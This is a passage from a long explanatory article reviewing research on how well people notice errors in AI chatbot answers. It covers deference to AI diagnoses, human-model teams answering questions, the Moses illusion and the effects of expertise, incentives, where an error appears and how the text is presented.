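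That may well be true, but the doctors' accuracy is weak evidence for it, because people who are right 11.5% of the time have very little accuracy to lose. A doctor who swaps one wrong diagnosis for the AI's different wrong diagnosis gets the same score as a doctor who resists the AI's suggestion and stays wrong.

Xu and colleagues point out that the two tasks aren't directly comparable, and they also gave the doctors' task to 320 medical students, which is a fairer test of knowledge. They called participants deferential if they were right only on cases where the AI was also right. Deferential participants were an estimated 7 percentage points more common among the students than among the doctors, and less expertise in skin disease was associated with a difference of similar size. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, which marked the study's publication in *Nature Medicine*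 in August 2026, uses the heading "Expertise as a firewall". The 7-point difference is real, but it suggests that expertise protects only partially.

Among doctors who read written explanations, the share who were deferential to the AI was 19 percentage points higher when they saw its suggestion before making their own diagnosis. Among lay people, the average increase was 8.4 points, which was not statistically significant. Final accuracy was about the same in either order.

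Lay people who deferred had also been less accurate on their own, at 65.8% compared with 72.5% for the rest. Some of this gap comes from how deferring was defined. A participant who answered correctly on at least one of the two items the AI got wrong was not counted as deferring, and more skilled people are more likely to do that however much they trust the AI. So not all of the gap can be attributed to less knowledgeable people relying more on the AI.

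### Answering what you know and copying the rest

These studies, all from human-computer interaction or medicine, measure how people cope with errors. AI oversight researchers have a more ambitious hope that a person and a model together might be more reliable than the model alone. Bowman and colleagues provided the best-known early evidence for this, using a 52-billion-parameter Anthropic assistant from 2022, which is very old by current standards.

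On four-option exam questions, participants working alone and the model asked directly each scored 57.2%. Together they scored 75.4%, while the best automatic method of questioning the model reached 65.6%. On questions about a long story, participants scored 48.6% alone, the model 66.9% at best, and the two together 76.8%. Participants said they tested the model by asking it for background facts before mentioning the question, putting each option to it as a separate true-or-false question, or resetting the conversation to see whether it would give the same answer again.

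Bowman and colleagues interpreted this cautiously. They had shown participants the right answer after each question, so participants learned to trust the model's facts and distrust its arithmetic. People overseeing a model on unsolved questions don't get that feedback. Participants also accepted some false claims because they sounded plausible. Even when their combined vote on the exam questions showed the highest possible confidence, it was right only 81% of the time.

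Recchia and colleagues suspect that participants answered what they knew and deferred to the model on the rest. A rough calculation suggests that this strategy could account for the whole gain on the exam questions. A participant who knows some of the answers and guesses the rest, with a one-in-four chance each time, must know about 43% of them to score 57.2%. If they instead copy the model on the other 57% of questions, without evaluating anything it wrote, and the model is right on 57.2% of those, their score becomes 43% plus 57.2% of 57%, or about 76%. That is almost exactly what the teams achieved.

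The assumptions are too rough to expect such a close match. People don't always know whether they know something, and the model is probably wrong more often on questions that people can't answer. Both would lower the score. But participants could get better answers from the model by asking it several questions, which would raise the score.

The calculation also shows why the advantage would shrink. For a person who knows 43% of the answers, it looks like this:

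| Model's accuracy alone | Accuracy if the person answers what they know and copies the rest | Gain over the model alone (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 57% | 76% | 18 |
| 75% | 86% | 11 |
| 90% | 94% | 4 |
| 99% | 99.4% | 0.4 |

Even this favors the person, because it assumes that a better model's errors are still spread evenly across the questions the person can and can't answer. If better models stop making mistakes about common knowledge first, the gain falls faster, and it reaches zero once the model knows everything the person does.

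The direct evidence comes from the transcripts. Participants averaged 4.5 messages in conversations that ended with a right answer to an exam question, compared with 5.6 in those that ended with a wrong one. Accuracy was highest when they sent none. A replication with a stronger model showed the same pattern, with averages of 3.6 and 5.8 messages. If cross-examining the model had produced the gains, longer conversations might have ended in right answers more often. But people also ask more about questions they find hard, so the same pattern could appear even if questioning helped. Recchia and colleagues claim only that the simple strategy may explain some of the improvement.

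Prior knowledge can't explain the results on the story questions, because nobody knew the stories beforehand. Participants had five minutes with a text that takes 15 to 30 minutes to read, yet the teams still beat the model by about ten points. The length of the conversation made no significant difference on these questions. According to Bowman and colleagues, participants asked the model for quotations and then looked for them in the story. So people who know none of the relevant facts beforehand can still evaluate a model's answers when they have a reliable source they can search in seconds.

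### Questions that almost nobody can answer

Recchia and colleagues wanted to see whether people could do more than answer what they know, so they used questions on law, medicine and Lojban that people mostly couldn't answer. The 192 participants in their first experiment scored 55% on these questions before using the model. When participants rated themselves as doing better than just guessing, they were still right only 60% of the time. On those questions, trusting their own view would have been less accurate than copying the model, which was right 75% of the time.

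The model was gpt-3.5-turbo-0301, which OpenAI released in March 2023. Each participant got four questions, and the model's direct answer, or "guess", was right on three and wrong on one. Participants knew that the model was usually right, but not on which questions. They could ask it anything but couldn't look anything up, and they spent about seven minutes on each question.

Afterwards, participants were right 71% of the time, a big improvement on 55% but significantly worse than the 75% they would have scored by copying the guess. When the guess was wrong, they got the right answer 72 out of 192 times, or 37.5%, compared with the 50% expected from flipping a coin.

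On average, participants became more confident in the model's guess even when it was wrong, but their confidence rose less than when it was right. Based on these average changes, a participant who began undecided would have ended up about 82% sure of a right guess and 69% sure of a wrong one.

Recchia and colleagues read all 72 conversations in which people answered correctly although the model had initially guessed wrong. In 20 of them, the model had switched to supporting the right answer. Four participants seemed to have entered the opposite of what they meant, six had learned nothing useful, and one had broken the rules by using an outside source. Only one reported already knowing the answer. In the other 40, the participant had drawn contradictory statements out of the model, pieced the answer together from its replies, or both.

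So participants overcame about 21% of the wrong guesses (40 of 192) by actually evaluating the model's claims. They mostly did this by comparing the claims with each other, which requires no anchor facts but relies on the model contradicting itself. Recchia and colleagues warn that this method would probably fail against a model that was consistently wrong or skilled at deception.

Before asking questions, half of the participants also read two short arguments by the model, one for each answer. This group moved less towards the model's guess and did better when the guess was wrong. Overall they scored 73%, against 69% for the others, but their improvement from start to finish was not significantly larger. The comparison on wrong guesses was also exploratory, not planned in advance. The effect might still be real, because an argument for the other side gives people with no relevant knowledge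 something that conflicts with the wrong answer.

### Twenty minutes of research

For their second experiment, Recchia and colleagues recruited 106 freelancers in the UK, paid them $17.50 a question, and gave them 48 questions on law, surgery and Lojban over several weeks. One question asked which of two Lojban sentences better translates "At the funeral, I could do nothing but cry". The sentences differed in one word, which meant "cry" in one and "scream" in the other.

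Participants first said how likely they thought each answer was. Next they read an answer, with reasons, from gpt-4-0613, a June 2023 version of GPT-4 that got 75% of the questions right. Then they spent about 20 minutes researching the question online without AI. Half also received a list of things to look up, which the same model had written to help them check its answer. For the funeral question, the list began with the exact meanings of the two words.

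People without the list were right 74% of the time, and people with it 73%. Both groups could have scored 75% by copying the model's answers without doing any research. The lists weren't very good. Experts reviewed the questions the model had got wrong and judged only 39% of its suggestions likely to lead a non-expert in a useful direction.

On average, the research also made people more confident in the model's answer when that answer was wrong. This happened even in a later wave, when the researchers offered participants $15 for a right answer. The research still had some value, because participants moved further towards right answers than wrong ones.

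Their notes suggest why. One person who had become surer of a wrong answer wrote that there was "no information which specifically disputed the answer provided by AI". Another had checked a legal answer, found that the evidence met several exceptions to the rule against hearsay, and "saw no reasoning that pointed to Option B". Li's learners used the same test to decide whether to check at all, accepting an answer if nothing conflicted with it. The test is more dangerous when people research an answer, because a wrong answer usually contains many true statements, and confirming each one feels like progress. Recchia and colleagues suspect that participants became more confident in the conclusion whenever they found support for any of the claims around it.

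Ten more people did the same research without seeing the model's answer. They averaged 73%, about the same as everyone else, but individual scores ranged from 50% to 90%, and the two best scored higher than all 106 people who had seen the answer. With only ten people, this may not hold up. But the scores of those who saw the answer were bunched much more tightly around the model's own 75%, as one would expect if they mostly followed it. Following the model helps a weak researcher but may lower a strong one's score.

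Both experiments used models that are now more than three years old. Repeating the experiments with a current model that is wrong a quarter of the time would require much harder questions, and participants would probably know even less about those.

In the second experiment, 16 of the 116 participants had worked or trained in medicine, 10 had done so in law, and 3 had learned an invented language. None of these backgrounds predicted how much confidence participants placed in the right answers. Background knowledge may still help within its own subject, because the analysis looked at each kind of experience across all the questions together. A nurse who did very well on surgery but no better than anyone else on contract law and Lojban would hardly stand out.

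Even a separate analysis of the surgery questions would reveal little about anchor facts. Someone with medical experience is more likely to know the particular fact that a wrong answer contradicts, but may not, and a person with no medical background might have learned it from a relative's operation. Recchia and colleagues asked people for their own answer before showing them the model's, as Xu and colleagues did with half of their participants, but this shows only which way a person was leaning, not what they knew.

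## Why do people miss errors that contradict facts they know?

People often miss errors that contradict facts they know because the wrong detail is similar to the right one. In trivia experiments, people who know the relevant fact typically overlook between a quarter and a half of such errors. Paying them to be accurate barely helps, and even experts miss some errors in their own field.

### The Moses illusion

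When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, most people say "two", including many who know that Noah took the animals. Psychologists call this the *Moses illusion*. Erickson and Mattson first demonstrated it in 1981, and *Moses, money, and multiple-choice* (Speckmann and Unkelbach, 2020) summarises their experiments.

Erickson and Mattson warned people that some questions might contain an error and have no answer. Across four questions like the one about Moses, participants who knew the relevant facts still gave the expected answer 52.3% of the time. When they turned the questions into statements, such as "Moses took two animals of each kind on the Ark", and asked people to judge them true or false, the rate fell to 26.5%. But this changed two things at once, because the wrong name now came at the start and people had to judge a statement instead of answering a question.

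Later experiments suggest that emphasizing the wrong name helps people notice it more than moving it does. *Moses and the Ark* (Büttner, 2002) tabulates two decades of these experiments, including a Dutch study in which people missed 25% of the errors at the front of a statement and 24% of those at the end. In a French-language study, people missed 9% of errors when the sentence drew attention to the wrong name ("It was Moses who took two animals of each kind"), but 34% when it drew attention to something else ("It was two animals of each kind that Moses took").

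Erickson and Mattson also tried different wrong names. Other biblical figures, such as Abraham, could slip past, but with Nixon the illusion disappeared.

The illusion is a clear case of knowledge neglect. *Fact or Fake?* (Fazio, 2020) describes a study in which Duke University undergraduates failed to notice the error in 41% of questions like these. The researchers included only students who later showed they knew the right answer, for example that Noah took the animals, so these students had the anchor fact but didn't use it.

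### How a wrong detail passes

People rarely meet a fact in the exact words they learned it in, so memory has to tolerate inexact matches. Kamas, Reder and Ayers (1996), in *Partial matching in the Moses illusion*, argue that this tolerance causes the illusion. On their account, readers compare a sentence with what they remember and accept it if enough of it fits. Moses fits well because he, like Noah, is a major figure in the Old Testament, while Nixon doesn't fit at all.

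If this is right, people should miss more errors when the wrong term is closely related to the right one. In another Dutch study in Büttner's table, people missed 29% of these errors, compared with 16% when the terms were less closely related.

People are also more likely to miss an error when the wrong name sounds like the right one. *The Moses, Mega-Moses, and Armstrong Illusions* (Shafto and MacKay, 2000) tested this with questions such as what Louis Armstrong famously said as he stepped onto the moon. Most people accept the question, even though they know Louis Armstrong was a jazz musician. When a wrong name resembled the right one in both sound and meaning, 51% of responses were correct, compared with 91% when the name was unrelated.

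The rest of the sentence also affects whether people notice an error. Barton and Sanford, whose experiments are also in Büttner's table, asked people where to bury the survivors of a plane crash. About 60% objected that survivors are alive. When the question said "injured" or "wounded", only 17.5% objected, although people know that the injured are alive. In another version, 26% objected if the accident was a plane crash and 80% if it was a bicycle crash. A plane crash makes people think of deaths and burials, so the question seems to make sense.

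The false claim that Ecuador grows the most bananas is hard to catch for the same reason. If the chatbot had named Iceland, even someone who had never heard about India's harvest would have objected. Language models learn which words tend to appear together, so they probably make plausible errors like Ecuador more often than obvious ones like Iceland.

### Do people notice the error and answer anyway?

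People may notice the error and answer anyway to be cooperative. In conversation, someone who hears a slip of the tongue often answers the question the speaker meant to ask. If participants say "two" for the same reason, even though they know Moses is wrong, the illusion has little to do with failing to notice errors.

People who notice errors but stay quiet need only an invitation to object, such as the report button that Li and colleagues gave their statistics learners, though such a button doesn't help people who haven't noticed the errors.

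According to Kamas and colleagues, Reder and Kusbit tested the cooperative explanation in 1991. They told some participants to ignore small mistakes and answer the intended question, and others to answer "can't say" whenever a question contained a mistake. If people notice the mistakes but choose to overlook them, reporting a mistake should be easier than ignoring it. But participants were faster and more accurate when told to ignore the mistakes.

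Reder and Kusbit also ruled out two simpler explanations. One was that people skip over the wrong word, but participants spent at least as long reading it when they missed the error as when they caught it. The other was that people can't recall the right fact in time. When participants studied the facts just before the test, they answered faster and knew more of the answers. But they still missed 31% of the errors, compared with 35% without studying, a difference too small to count as an improvement.

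Speckmann and Unkelbach weren't fully convinced by the comparison of instructions, because it assumes that people remember the instructions and follow them. In four experiments with 914 people, they displayed the option to object with every question. Half of the 40 questions contained an error, and participants chose between the expected answer, a wrong answer, "can't say" and "don't know".

This should have greatly reduced the illusion if people had been noticing errors and politely ignoring them. But the 98 students in the first experiment chose the expected answer to 49% of the faulty questions. In the second experiment, 200 people online did so 53% of the time, even though they had a clearer option, "This question can't be answered in this form".

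Afterwards, the online participants answered direct questions, such as which biblical figure took the animals onto the Ark, and got 73% right. Leaving out the facts they didn't know lowered the illusion rate only from 54% to 52%. These averages imply a rate of around 60% when participants didn't know the fact, so knowing it made surprisingly little difference.

The true difference may be somewhat larger, because some participants who failed the direct question may have known the answer until they read the faulty version. Bottoms, Eslick and Marsh (2010) found in *Memory and the Moses illusion* that missing an error can harm memory for the fact it contradicts. A checker who misses an error can therefore become less able to remember the anchor fact that should have exposed it.

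### Paying people to be careful

In their last two experiments, Speckmann and Unkelbach paid some students 15 or 30 cents for each correct answer and deducted the same amount for each wrong one. A student on the higher rate could earn €12 on top of a €4 fee. Across both experiments, students on the higher rate gave an average of 7.8 illusory answers to the 20 faulty questions, compared with 8.9 for students without these incentives. The researchers calculate that they paid about €4 for each illusory answer they prevented.

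Even this small gain doesn't show that students noticed more errors, because the number of correct answers hardly changed. Students with money at stake chose "don't know" more often, which cost them nothing, so they had probably become more cautious about answering.

If researchers count only the errors people catch, more caution can look like better checking. Kamas and colleagues had students study the correct facts before the test, with either the name ("NOAH") or the number ("TWO") in capital letters. Students missed 24% of the errors when the name was capitalized and 33% when the number was. But when the name was capitalized, they also objected slightly more often to sound questions. After allowing for this, the researchers found no significant difference in students' ability to tell faulty questions from sound ones. With only 27 students, they could easily have missed a modest improvement.

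In another experiment by Kamas and colleagues, students did catch more errors. Before some of the faulty questions, they answered one that brought out a difference between the wrong term and the right one (for Moses, it might be about the Ten Commandments). They then missed 30% of the errors, compared with 42% after an irrelevant question. It may help readers to think about how Moses differs from Noah, rather than only being told to watch for mistakes.

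A chatbot user who simply becomes more suspicious may catch more errors, but will also raise more false alarms.

### A second look

In *Moses illusions, fast and slow*, Beucler, Voudouri and De Neys (2025) tested whether people catch these errors by stopping to think. They gave 100 people 20 questions about facts that most people know, and half of the questions were faulty. Participants first had five seconds to answer each question while also remembering a pattern of crosses, which left them little chance to reflect. They then saw the question again with no time limit.

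Participants caught 20% of the errors under time pressure and 36% after reflection. On questions without errors, they answered 89% and 92% correctly. When Beucler and colleagues repeated the experiment with a four-second limit and a harder pattern, the catch rate rose from 13% to 34% after reflection.

So a second look helps a lot, but people still missed almost two-thirds of the errors even with unlimited time and a warning that some questions were impossible to answer. People also sometimes noticed an error straight away, without needing to reflect. In the first experiment, when people ended up with the right answer to a faulty question, about half the time they had already given that answer under time pressure.

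People who fell for the illusion also seemed to sense that something was wrong. Under time pressure, their confidence in their wrong answers averaged 72%, compared with 90% for correct answers to sound questions. A checker might hope to use this feeling as a warning and look up anything that seems even slightly doubtful.

But much of the drop in confidence came from people who went on to correct themselves. Those who stuck with the wrong answer were only slightly less confident than usual, and the difference was not statistically significant when the researchers excluded "don't know" answers. People were also more confident in their mistakes on the questions that fooled the most people. A lack of doubt is therefore weak evidence that a claim is true, especially when the error is convincing, though doubt is still a good reason to check.

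### Experts make the same mistake

Trivia is a hard test of knowledge because people may have barely thought about a subject like Noah since childhood. They might be less likely to overlook facts they use every day.

Cantor and Marsh (2017), in *Expertise effects in the Moses illusion*, tested this with graduate students in biology and history. Both groups looked for errors while answering questions from both fields, such as "In what US state were the forty-niners searching for oil?" (They were searching for gold, in California.) Each group did better in its own field, which a general difference in carefulness between biologists and historians can't explain.

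Students missed fewer errors in their own field and were less likely to repeat those errors later. But they still missed some, even when Cantor and Marsh bolded and underlined the wrong words. The students are unlikely to have simply skipped words that stood out so much.

This seems to conflict with Reder and Kusbit's finding that studying the facts beforehand didn't help. One possible explanation is that experts understand the terms more richly, as well as recalling the facts faster. A historian who reads "forty-niners" may think of gold pans and the town of Sacramento, neither of which fits with oil. Someone who has just memorised one sentence about the gold rush has fewer associations that conflict with "oil". If so, a fact learned from a quick search may be a less effective anchor fact than the same fact is for someone who knows the subject.

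### Brain responses to AI errors

Unlike these experiments, *How do Humans Process AI-generated Hallucination Contents* (Zhu, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) used errors made by AI. The researchers recorded readers' brain activity with electroencephalography (EEG), which measures electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp.

Each of the 27 participants looked at a picture for six seconds, then read a description of it one word at a time and said whether it matched. The descriptions came from Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a small AI model that can process images. Half of the 120 sentences contained an error about what was in the picture.

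Participants judged 84% of the sentences correctly. They caught 86% to 91% of the errors, depending on the type, which implies they wrongly rejected around a fifth of the correct sentences.

When people caught an error, the wrong word produced a stronger brain response than correct words. The difference began within about a tenth of a second, in signals that researchers associate with attention, and continued in later signals associated with working out meaning and reconsidering it. When people missed an error, Zhu and colleagues found no significant difference between responses to the wrong word and to correct words. A program trained on the recordings could distinguish caught errors from correct words very well but did little better than chance with missed errors.

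This fits the idea that readers who miss an error process it as an ordinary word, rather than detecting a conflict and then dismissing it. But the evidence is thin. Each person missed only about seven errors, and a small difference could have gone undetected. The recordings also can't show whether the weaker response caused people to miss the error or resulted from their missing it.

The experiment is even less informative about prior knowledge. Zhu and colleagues chose a task that required almost none, so that participants' different backgrounds wouldn't affect the results. Participants had to compare the text with a picture they had just seen. Someone who missed a mistake about the number of chairs may have known the right number and failed to use it, which would resemble knowledge neglect. Or they may never have counted the chairs, and so had no anchor fact to neglect. The researchers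 suggest repeating the experiment with specialists in fields such as medicine and law.

### What this means for the noticing rate

The 60% noticing rate assumed for the reader of the Marie Curie biography is almost exactly the rate among the Duke students. Other tasks give different rates, and the table shows how each would change that reader's chance of catching at least one of the two errors.

| Task | Noticing rate among people who know the fact | Chance of catching at least one of two errors |
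|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice trivia (Speckmann and Unkelbach) | At most 48% | 23% |
| Trivia questions, Duke students (Fazio) | 59% | 28% |
| True-or-false statements (Erickson and Mattson) | About 74% | 34% |
| Paragraphs, error in a subordinate clause (Baker and Wagner) | 69% | 32% |
| Paragraphs, error in a main clause (Baker and Wagner) | 80% | 37% |

The last two rows come from a 1987 study in Büttner's table, in which Baker and Wagner had people read short factual paragraphs and underline anything false. Of these tasks, this is the most like checking an AI answer. The difference between the clauses suggests that a false detail is easier to miss when a sentence mentions it in passing.

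Raising the noticing rate from the worst in the table to the best increases the chance of catching an error by only 14 percentage points, because the reader has anchor facts for just a quarter of the claims. The noticing rate matters more for a reader with high coverage, such as a doctor reading about a common illness, because most of the errors the doctor misses will contradict something they know.

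All of these rates could be too high or too low for AI answers. The error in a trivia question is part of the background, and the reader is trying to answer something else. A chatbot usually states its false claims outright, which should make them easier to catch. But most people learned the trivia facts at school or from popular culture, and each question was only a sentence long, which may have made those errors easier to catch than errors in a chatbot's answer.

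On the other hand, participants in most of these experiments knew that some sentences were faulty, and finding the errors was part of their task, whereas someone who asks a chatbot about Marie Curie is usually trying to learn about her. Half the questions in Speckmann and Unkelbach's experiments were faulty, a far higher error rate than in most answers from a good chatbot, and people tend to catch fewer errors when errors are rare.

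A long answer can also repeat a mistake. Fazio reports that people who know Einstein proposed the theory of relativity are more likely to believe it was Newton after reading the false claim twice. A checker who misses an error the first time may therefore find it more believable when the chatbot repeats it.

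## How does the place of an error affect whether it is caught?

Readers reject more false statements about facts they know than about facts they don't, but when reading a story they absorb both kinds equally. They catch fewer errors when errors are rare, and even experts struggle to find a flaw in an argument that reaches the right conclusion. There is less evidence on whether errors are easier to catch early or late in an answer, and most of it doesn't come from people reading AI answers.

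### Errors on known and unknown facts

Fazio, Barber and colleagues (2013), in *Creating illusions of knowledge*, tested whether errors do much less harm when readers know the correct fact and so could recognise the error. They first asked people general-knowledge questions to find out which of the relevant facts each person knew. Two weeks later, the same people read stories containing errors such as "Franklin invented the light bulb", then took another general-knowledge test.

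Reading an error made people more likely to give it as their answer. The effect was just as large when they had known the right answer two weeks earlier, and it appeared even for answers they had originally given with the highest confidence.

But repeating an error doesn't reliably show that a reader failed to notice it. A reader may skim past "Franklin" and still answer "Edison" on the test, or notice the mistake and later write "Franklin" because the name comes to mind first. In *Slowing presentation speed increases illusions of knowledge*, researchers slowed the stories down to give people time to notice the errors, and people repeated more of them afterwards. The extra time probably helped them remember the story, including its mistakes. Fazio, writing in The Conversation, describes a similar result when researchers put the critical information in red and told readers to pay attention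 to it.

In both the truth-effect experiment described earlier and the study by Cantor and Marsh, knowledge helped when people were asked to judge statements directly. But Fazio reports that when participants read the stories one sentence at a time and decided whether each sentence contained an error, they caught about 30% of the errors, although they knew enough to catch at least 70%. This implies that they noticed at most 43% of the errors they knew enough to catch. At that rate, the reader of the Curie biography would have about a 20% chance of catching at least one of its two errors.

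Readers can also reject true claims because those claims conflict with their beliefs. In one experiment in *More than true or false*, people judged claims about scientific issues, some of which fitted their beliefs and some of which didn't.

| How the claim relates to the reader's beliefs | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fits them | 86% | 60% | 26 |
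| Neutral | 78% | 46% | 32 |
| Contradicts them | 59% | 29% | 30 |

People accepted far fewer false claims when the claims contradicted their beliefs, but they also accepted fewer true ones, by about as much, so they were no better at telling the two apart than with neutral claims. A belief about an issue is broader and less reliable than an anchor fact, so someone who is sure that exporters pick bananas green might do better. A belief that agrees with a false claim is like a false anchor, and the top row shows that people accepted most of the false claims that agreed with what they already thought.

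No study appears to have tested what each reader knows and then planted errors in AI answers, some about facts the reader knows and some about facts they don't, as Fazio and colleagues did with stories. The story experiments can't fill this gap because their readers were following a plot, and the main measure was what they remembered afterwards.

### Errors that come early or late

An error that a reader notices can change how they treat the answers that follow. Nourani, King and Ragan (2020) studied this in *The Role of Domain Expertise in User Trust*, using a simulated AI system that named insects and other arthropods in photographs. They analysed data from 55 people who had studied entomology at university for at least a year and 56 who knew little or nothing about it. Everyone saw the same 40 photographs, 19 named correctly and 21 incorrectly. Some saw all the correct names first, and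 others saw all the incorrect ones first. Participants rated their trust in the system after every five photographs.

The order of the errors affected trust only among the people who knew entomology. Those who saw the errors first began with low trust, which rose only slightly although the system made no mistakes in the second half. One of them noticed the improvement but still distrusted the system because its early mistakes "were too scandalous". Those who saw the errors last began with high trust and lost it as the mistakes appeared. The novices trusted the system about equally in either order and overestimated its accuracy. Nourani and colleagues suggest that the novices may have been unable to tell which names were wrong.

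This experiment measured trust, so it doesn't show whether early errors are easier to spot. It does suggest that an early error is a more useful warning, if the reader knows the anchor fact that exposes it. A reader who notices a wrong birth year in the first line of the Curie biography can be wary of the other 19 claims, but one who finds the mistake in the last line may already have believed the rest. The warning might be weaker with a modern chatbot, because a single mistake is much easier to excuse than a long run of them.

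An error may also be harder to find in a longer text. In *The illusion of knowing*, Glenberg, Wilkinson and Epstein asked people to search for contradictions between neighbouring sentences. People more often missed the contradiction while believing they had understood the text when the text was three paragraphs long than when it was shorter. The contradiction came at the end in both cases, so the difference seems to come from the amount of text before it.

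The clearest measurements of how an error's position in a long document affects whether it is caught come from AI judges. *Long-form RewardBench* (2026) tested two judges on long answers with errors in different places. GPT-4o was worst at detecting errors in the middle, and it generally did worse as answers got longer. The other judge, a model that only outputs a score, did best when the error was near the end. In *Are Large Language Models Reliable Reviewers?* (2026), which used financial documents, models found errors most easily in the last third and least easily in the middle third. The paper compares this to people's tendency to remember the beginning and end of what they read, but that doesn't show that human checkers have the same weakness. Still, someone who asks a second AI to check a long answer may get the least help with the middle.

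### When errors become rare

Bottoms and colleagues studied questions like the one about Moses and varied how many contained errors. People were better at catching errors when errors were more common. Perhaps each error they caught reminded them to look for more.

This suggests that as AI systems make fewer mistakes, people will catch a smaller share of those that remain. Suppose someone reads 1,000 claims by a chatbot, 100 of them false, with the 25% coverage and 60% noticing rate assumed for the Curie biography. They catch 15 errors and miss 85. If a better chatbot makes only 10 errors per 1,000 claims, and the reader's noticing rate halves to 30% because errors are so rare, they catch fewer than one error on average and miss about nine.

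The reader now misses 93% of the errors instead of 85%, but believes far fewer false claims. Even if they stopped noticing errors, they would believe only 10 false claims. For a reader who already caught few errors, a more accurate chatbot more than makes up for being less vigilant.

Better answers may not reduce the number of errors people miss if people respond by using the AI more. Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, gave 577 people an AI tool for making diagrams that failed 10%, 30% or 50% of the time. People who saw more errors used it less. Surprisingly, failures on easy diagrams didn't reduce their use significantly more than failures on hard ones. If the reader in the example came to rely on the better chatbot for ten times as many claims, they would miss about 93 errors, slightly more than before. Those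 errors would be spread across 10,000 claims, so each claim would still be much safer to believe, but the reader might previously have checked some of the extra claims with a doctor or lawyer.

As with the trivia experiments, an unusually high error rate may have raised the catch rate in one study of AI reasoning. Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, asked 125 people to check AI solutions to school maths problems and find the wrong step. With ordinary step-by-step text, they succeeded 73.5% of the time. But 450 of the 500 solutions in the researchers' collection contained an error, so anyone who assumed a solution was wrong would usually have been right. A person using a good chatbot for school maths has no such reason to keep looking for an error.

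### Errors in a step of reasoning

The participants in that experiment needed few anchor facts. If a solution adds 40 and 35 and gets 85, anyone who can add can catch the mistake. This is probably one reason they did so much better than the statistics learners in Li and colleagues' study. The learners were also trying to learn from the chatbot, while Zhou's participants had been told to judge its work.

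Whether readers catch a faulty step also depends on how the reasoning is laid out. For *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (2026), Lim, Shin and Hong planted one error in each of 42 pieces of reasoning by GPT-5, OpenAI's 2025 model. Most of the errors were wrong calculations or statements that contradicted the problem, so readers could usually find them without outside knowledge. The 50 participants saw six layouts and found the faulty step 96% of the time in plain step-by-step reasoning, but 57% when the model wrote a plan and then carried it out, and 52% when it filled in a general template.

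The plan was nevertheless the most popular layout. People also wrongly saw errors in 19% of sound reasoning when it was laid out as a plan, compared with 8% when it was laid out as plain steps. A plan may make an answer look easier to check without actually making it easier. However, each participant judged each layout only once in this part of the study, and the planted errors may not have been equally hard to spot in every layout. Lim and colleagues caution that the results may depend on the type and location of the error.

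Zhou and colleagues found that changing the layout of the reasoning helped. Their best layout, an interactive diagram linking each quantity to the next, raised success from 73.5% to 85.6%. This is compatible with Lim and colleagues' result, because Zhou and colleagues changed only how they displayed the reasoning, while Lim and colleagues used different prompts that also changed the wording and the steps.

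### When the conclusion is right

Readers can miss a mistake in the argument for a correct conclusion. For example, an AI-written biography of Marie Curie might correctly say that she won a second Nobel Prize in 1911 but give the wrong reason for the award. A reader who knows about the prize can confirm the main point and may not question the explanation.

The best evidence on this question comes from experts. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) contains long solutions to hard problems in medicine, mathematics, science, programming, law and Lojban, with experts' notes on the errors in the flawed ones. One set consists of arguments about whether a computer program does its job. When an argument reached the wrong verdict, an expert's account of the flaw matched the reference account 60% of the time. When an argument reached the right verdict for a bad reason, the match rate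 fell to 26%. The best AI model's rate fell similarly, from 77% to 40%.

Recchia and colleagues examined the failures and found that people and models often missed subtle errors in arguments that reached the right conclusion. Someone who knows that an argument's conclusion is wrong knows that it must contain a flaw, and can work backwards to find it. An argument can also have several weaknesses, and two experts may reasonably disagree about which one matters, so the 26% doesn't mean that experts overlooked the other 74%. The researchers acknowledge that this ambiguity may explain part of the low score.

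Failing to notice a faulty step often does no harm to someone who only wants the answer. *ReasoningFlow* (2026) traced errors through the long working that AI reasoning models produce before they answer. About 80% of the wrong steps had no connection to the final answer, often because the model had abandoned that line of reasoning. Another 6% fed into an answer that was right anyway, and only 14% led to a wrong one. Finding a mistake in a model's working is therefore weak evidence that its answer is wrong. A missed error in a polished explanation can still do harm, because a student may learn the faulty step along with the answer.

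When reading ordinary prose, people can miss a detail that conflicts with their sense of the main point. In *Failures to Detect Contradictions in a Text*, many readers did not notice that a brief paragraph contradicted itself. When they recalled it later, they often left out one or both of the contradictory statements or found a way to reconcile them. The researchers suggest that these readers held too firmly to their overall interpretation of the text or to their prior beliefs. This fits the earlier finding that people underline fewer errors in subordinate clauses than in main ones.

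### The same errors in a chat and in an article

In *Conversational presentation mode increases credibility judgements during information search with ChatGPT* (2024), Anderl, Klein and colleagues tested whether people judge the same text differently when it seems to come from a chatbot. Participants read the text on a Wikipedia-style page, watched a video of ChatGPT typing it, or heard it from Alexa, Amazon's voice assistant. Half the texts contained mistakes, some of which required no outside knowledge to catch, such as advice to make loud noises near a wolf so that it wouldn't notice you.

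People rated how credible each text was, and the researchers compared the ratings for accurate and inaccurate texts. In both experiments, people were worse at telling the two apart when they listened to Alexa than when they read the encyclopedia page. ChatGPT didn't differ significantly from the encyclopedia in the first experiment, with 556 people, but people did worse with ChatGPT in the second, with 666. The ChatGPT groups watched a video of someone else's chat, which differs from using a chatbot. A video may be harder to reread than a page, but it lacks the back-and-forth of a real conversation, which Anderl and colleagues expect would make the effect stronger.

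Zalass-Knyziak and Cantarero (2026), in *Trusting health information from large language models, online articles, and discussion forums*, found a clearer difference between formats. They showed 405 people in Poland still images of two true and two false health texts, presented as an online article, a ChatGPT conversation or a forum post. The true texts scored between 3.1 and 3.2 on a five-point credibility scale in every format. The false texts scored 2.2 as articles, 2.6 as ChatGPT conversations and 2.8 as forum posts.

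The forum's high score suggests that the problem isn't specific to AI, although the forum post's username hinted at medical expertise. There were only two false texts, one recommending urine therapy and the other claiming that most people with high blood pressure don't need drugs, so the size of the difference could easily change with other topics.

Zalass-Knyziak and Cantarero didn't measure what participants knew about medicine, so the higher ratings have two possible explanations. The chat format may have made people who knew enough to catch the error less likely to notice it, or it may have made people who knew no relevant facts more willing to trust the text. More careful reading could help the first group, but the second would need another source.

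## If the parts I know are right, can I trust the rest?

You can trust the rest only a little more than before. If you start with no idea how reliable a chatbot is and find that the five claims you know about are right, you should still expect about one in seven of the other claims to be wrong. That estimate is too low if the chatbot makes more mistakes about obscure facts than about familiar ones, as most of the evidence suggests it does.

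### What five correct claims imply

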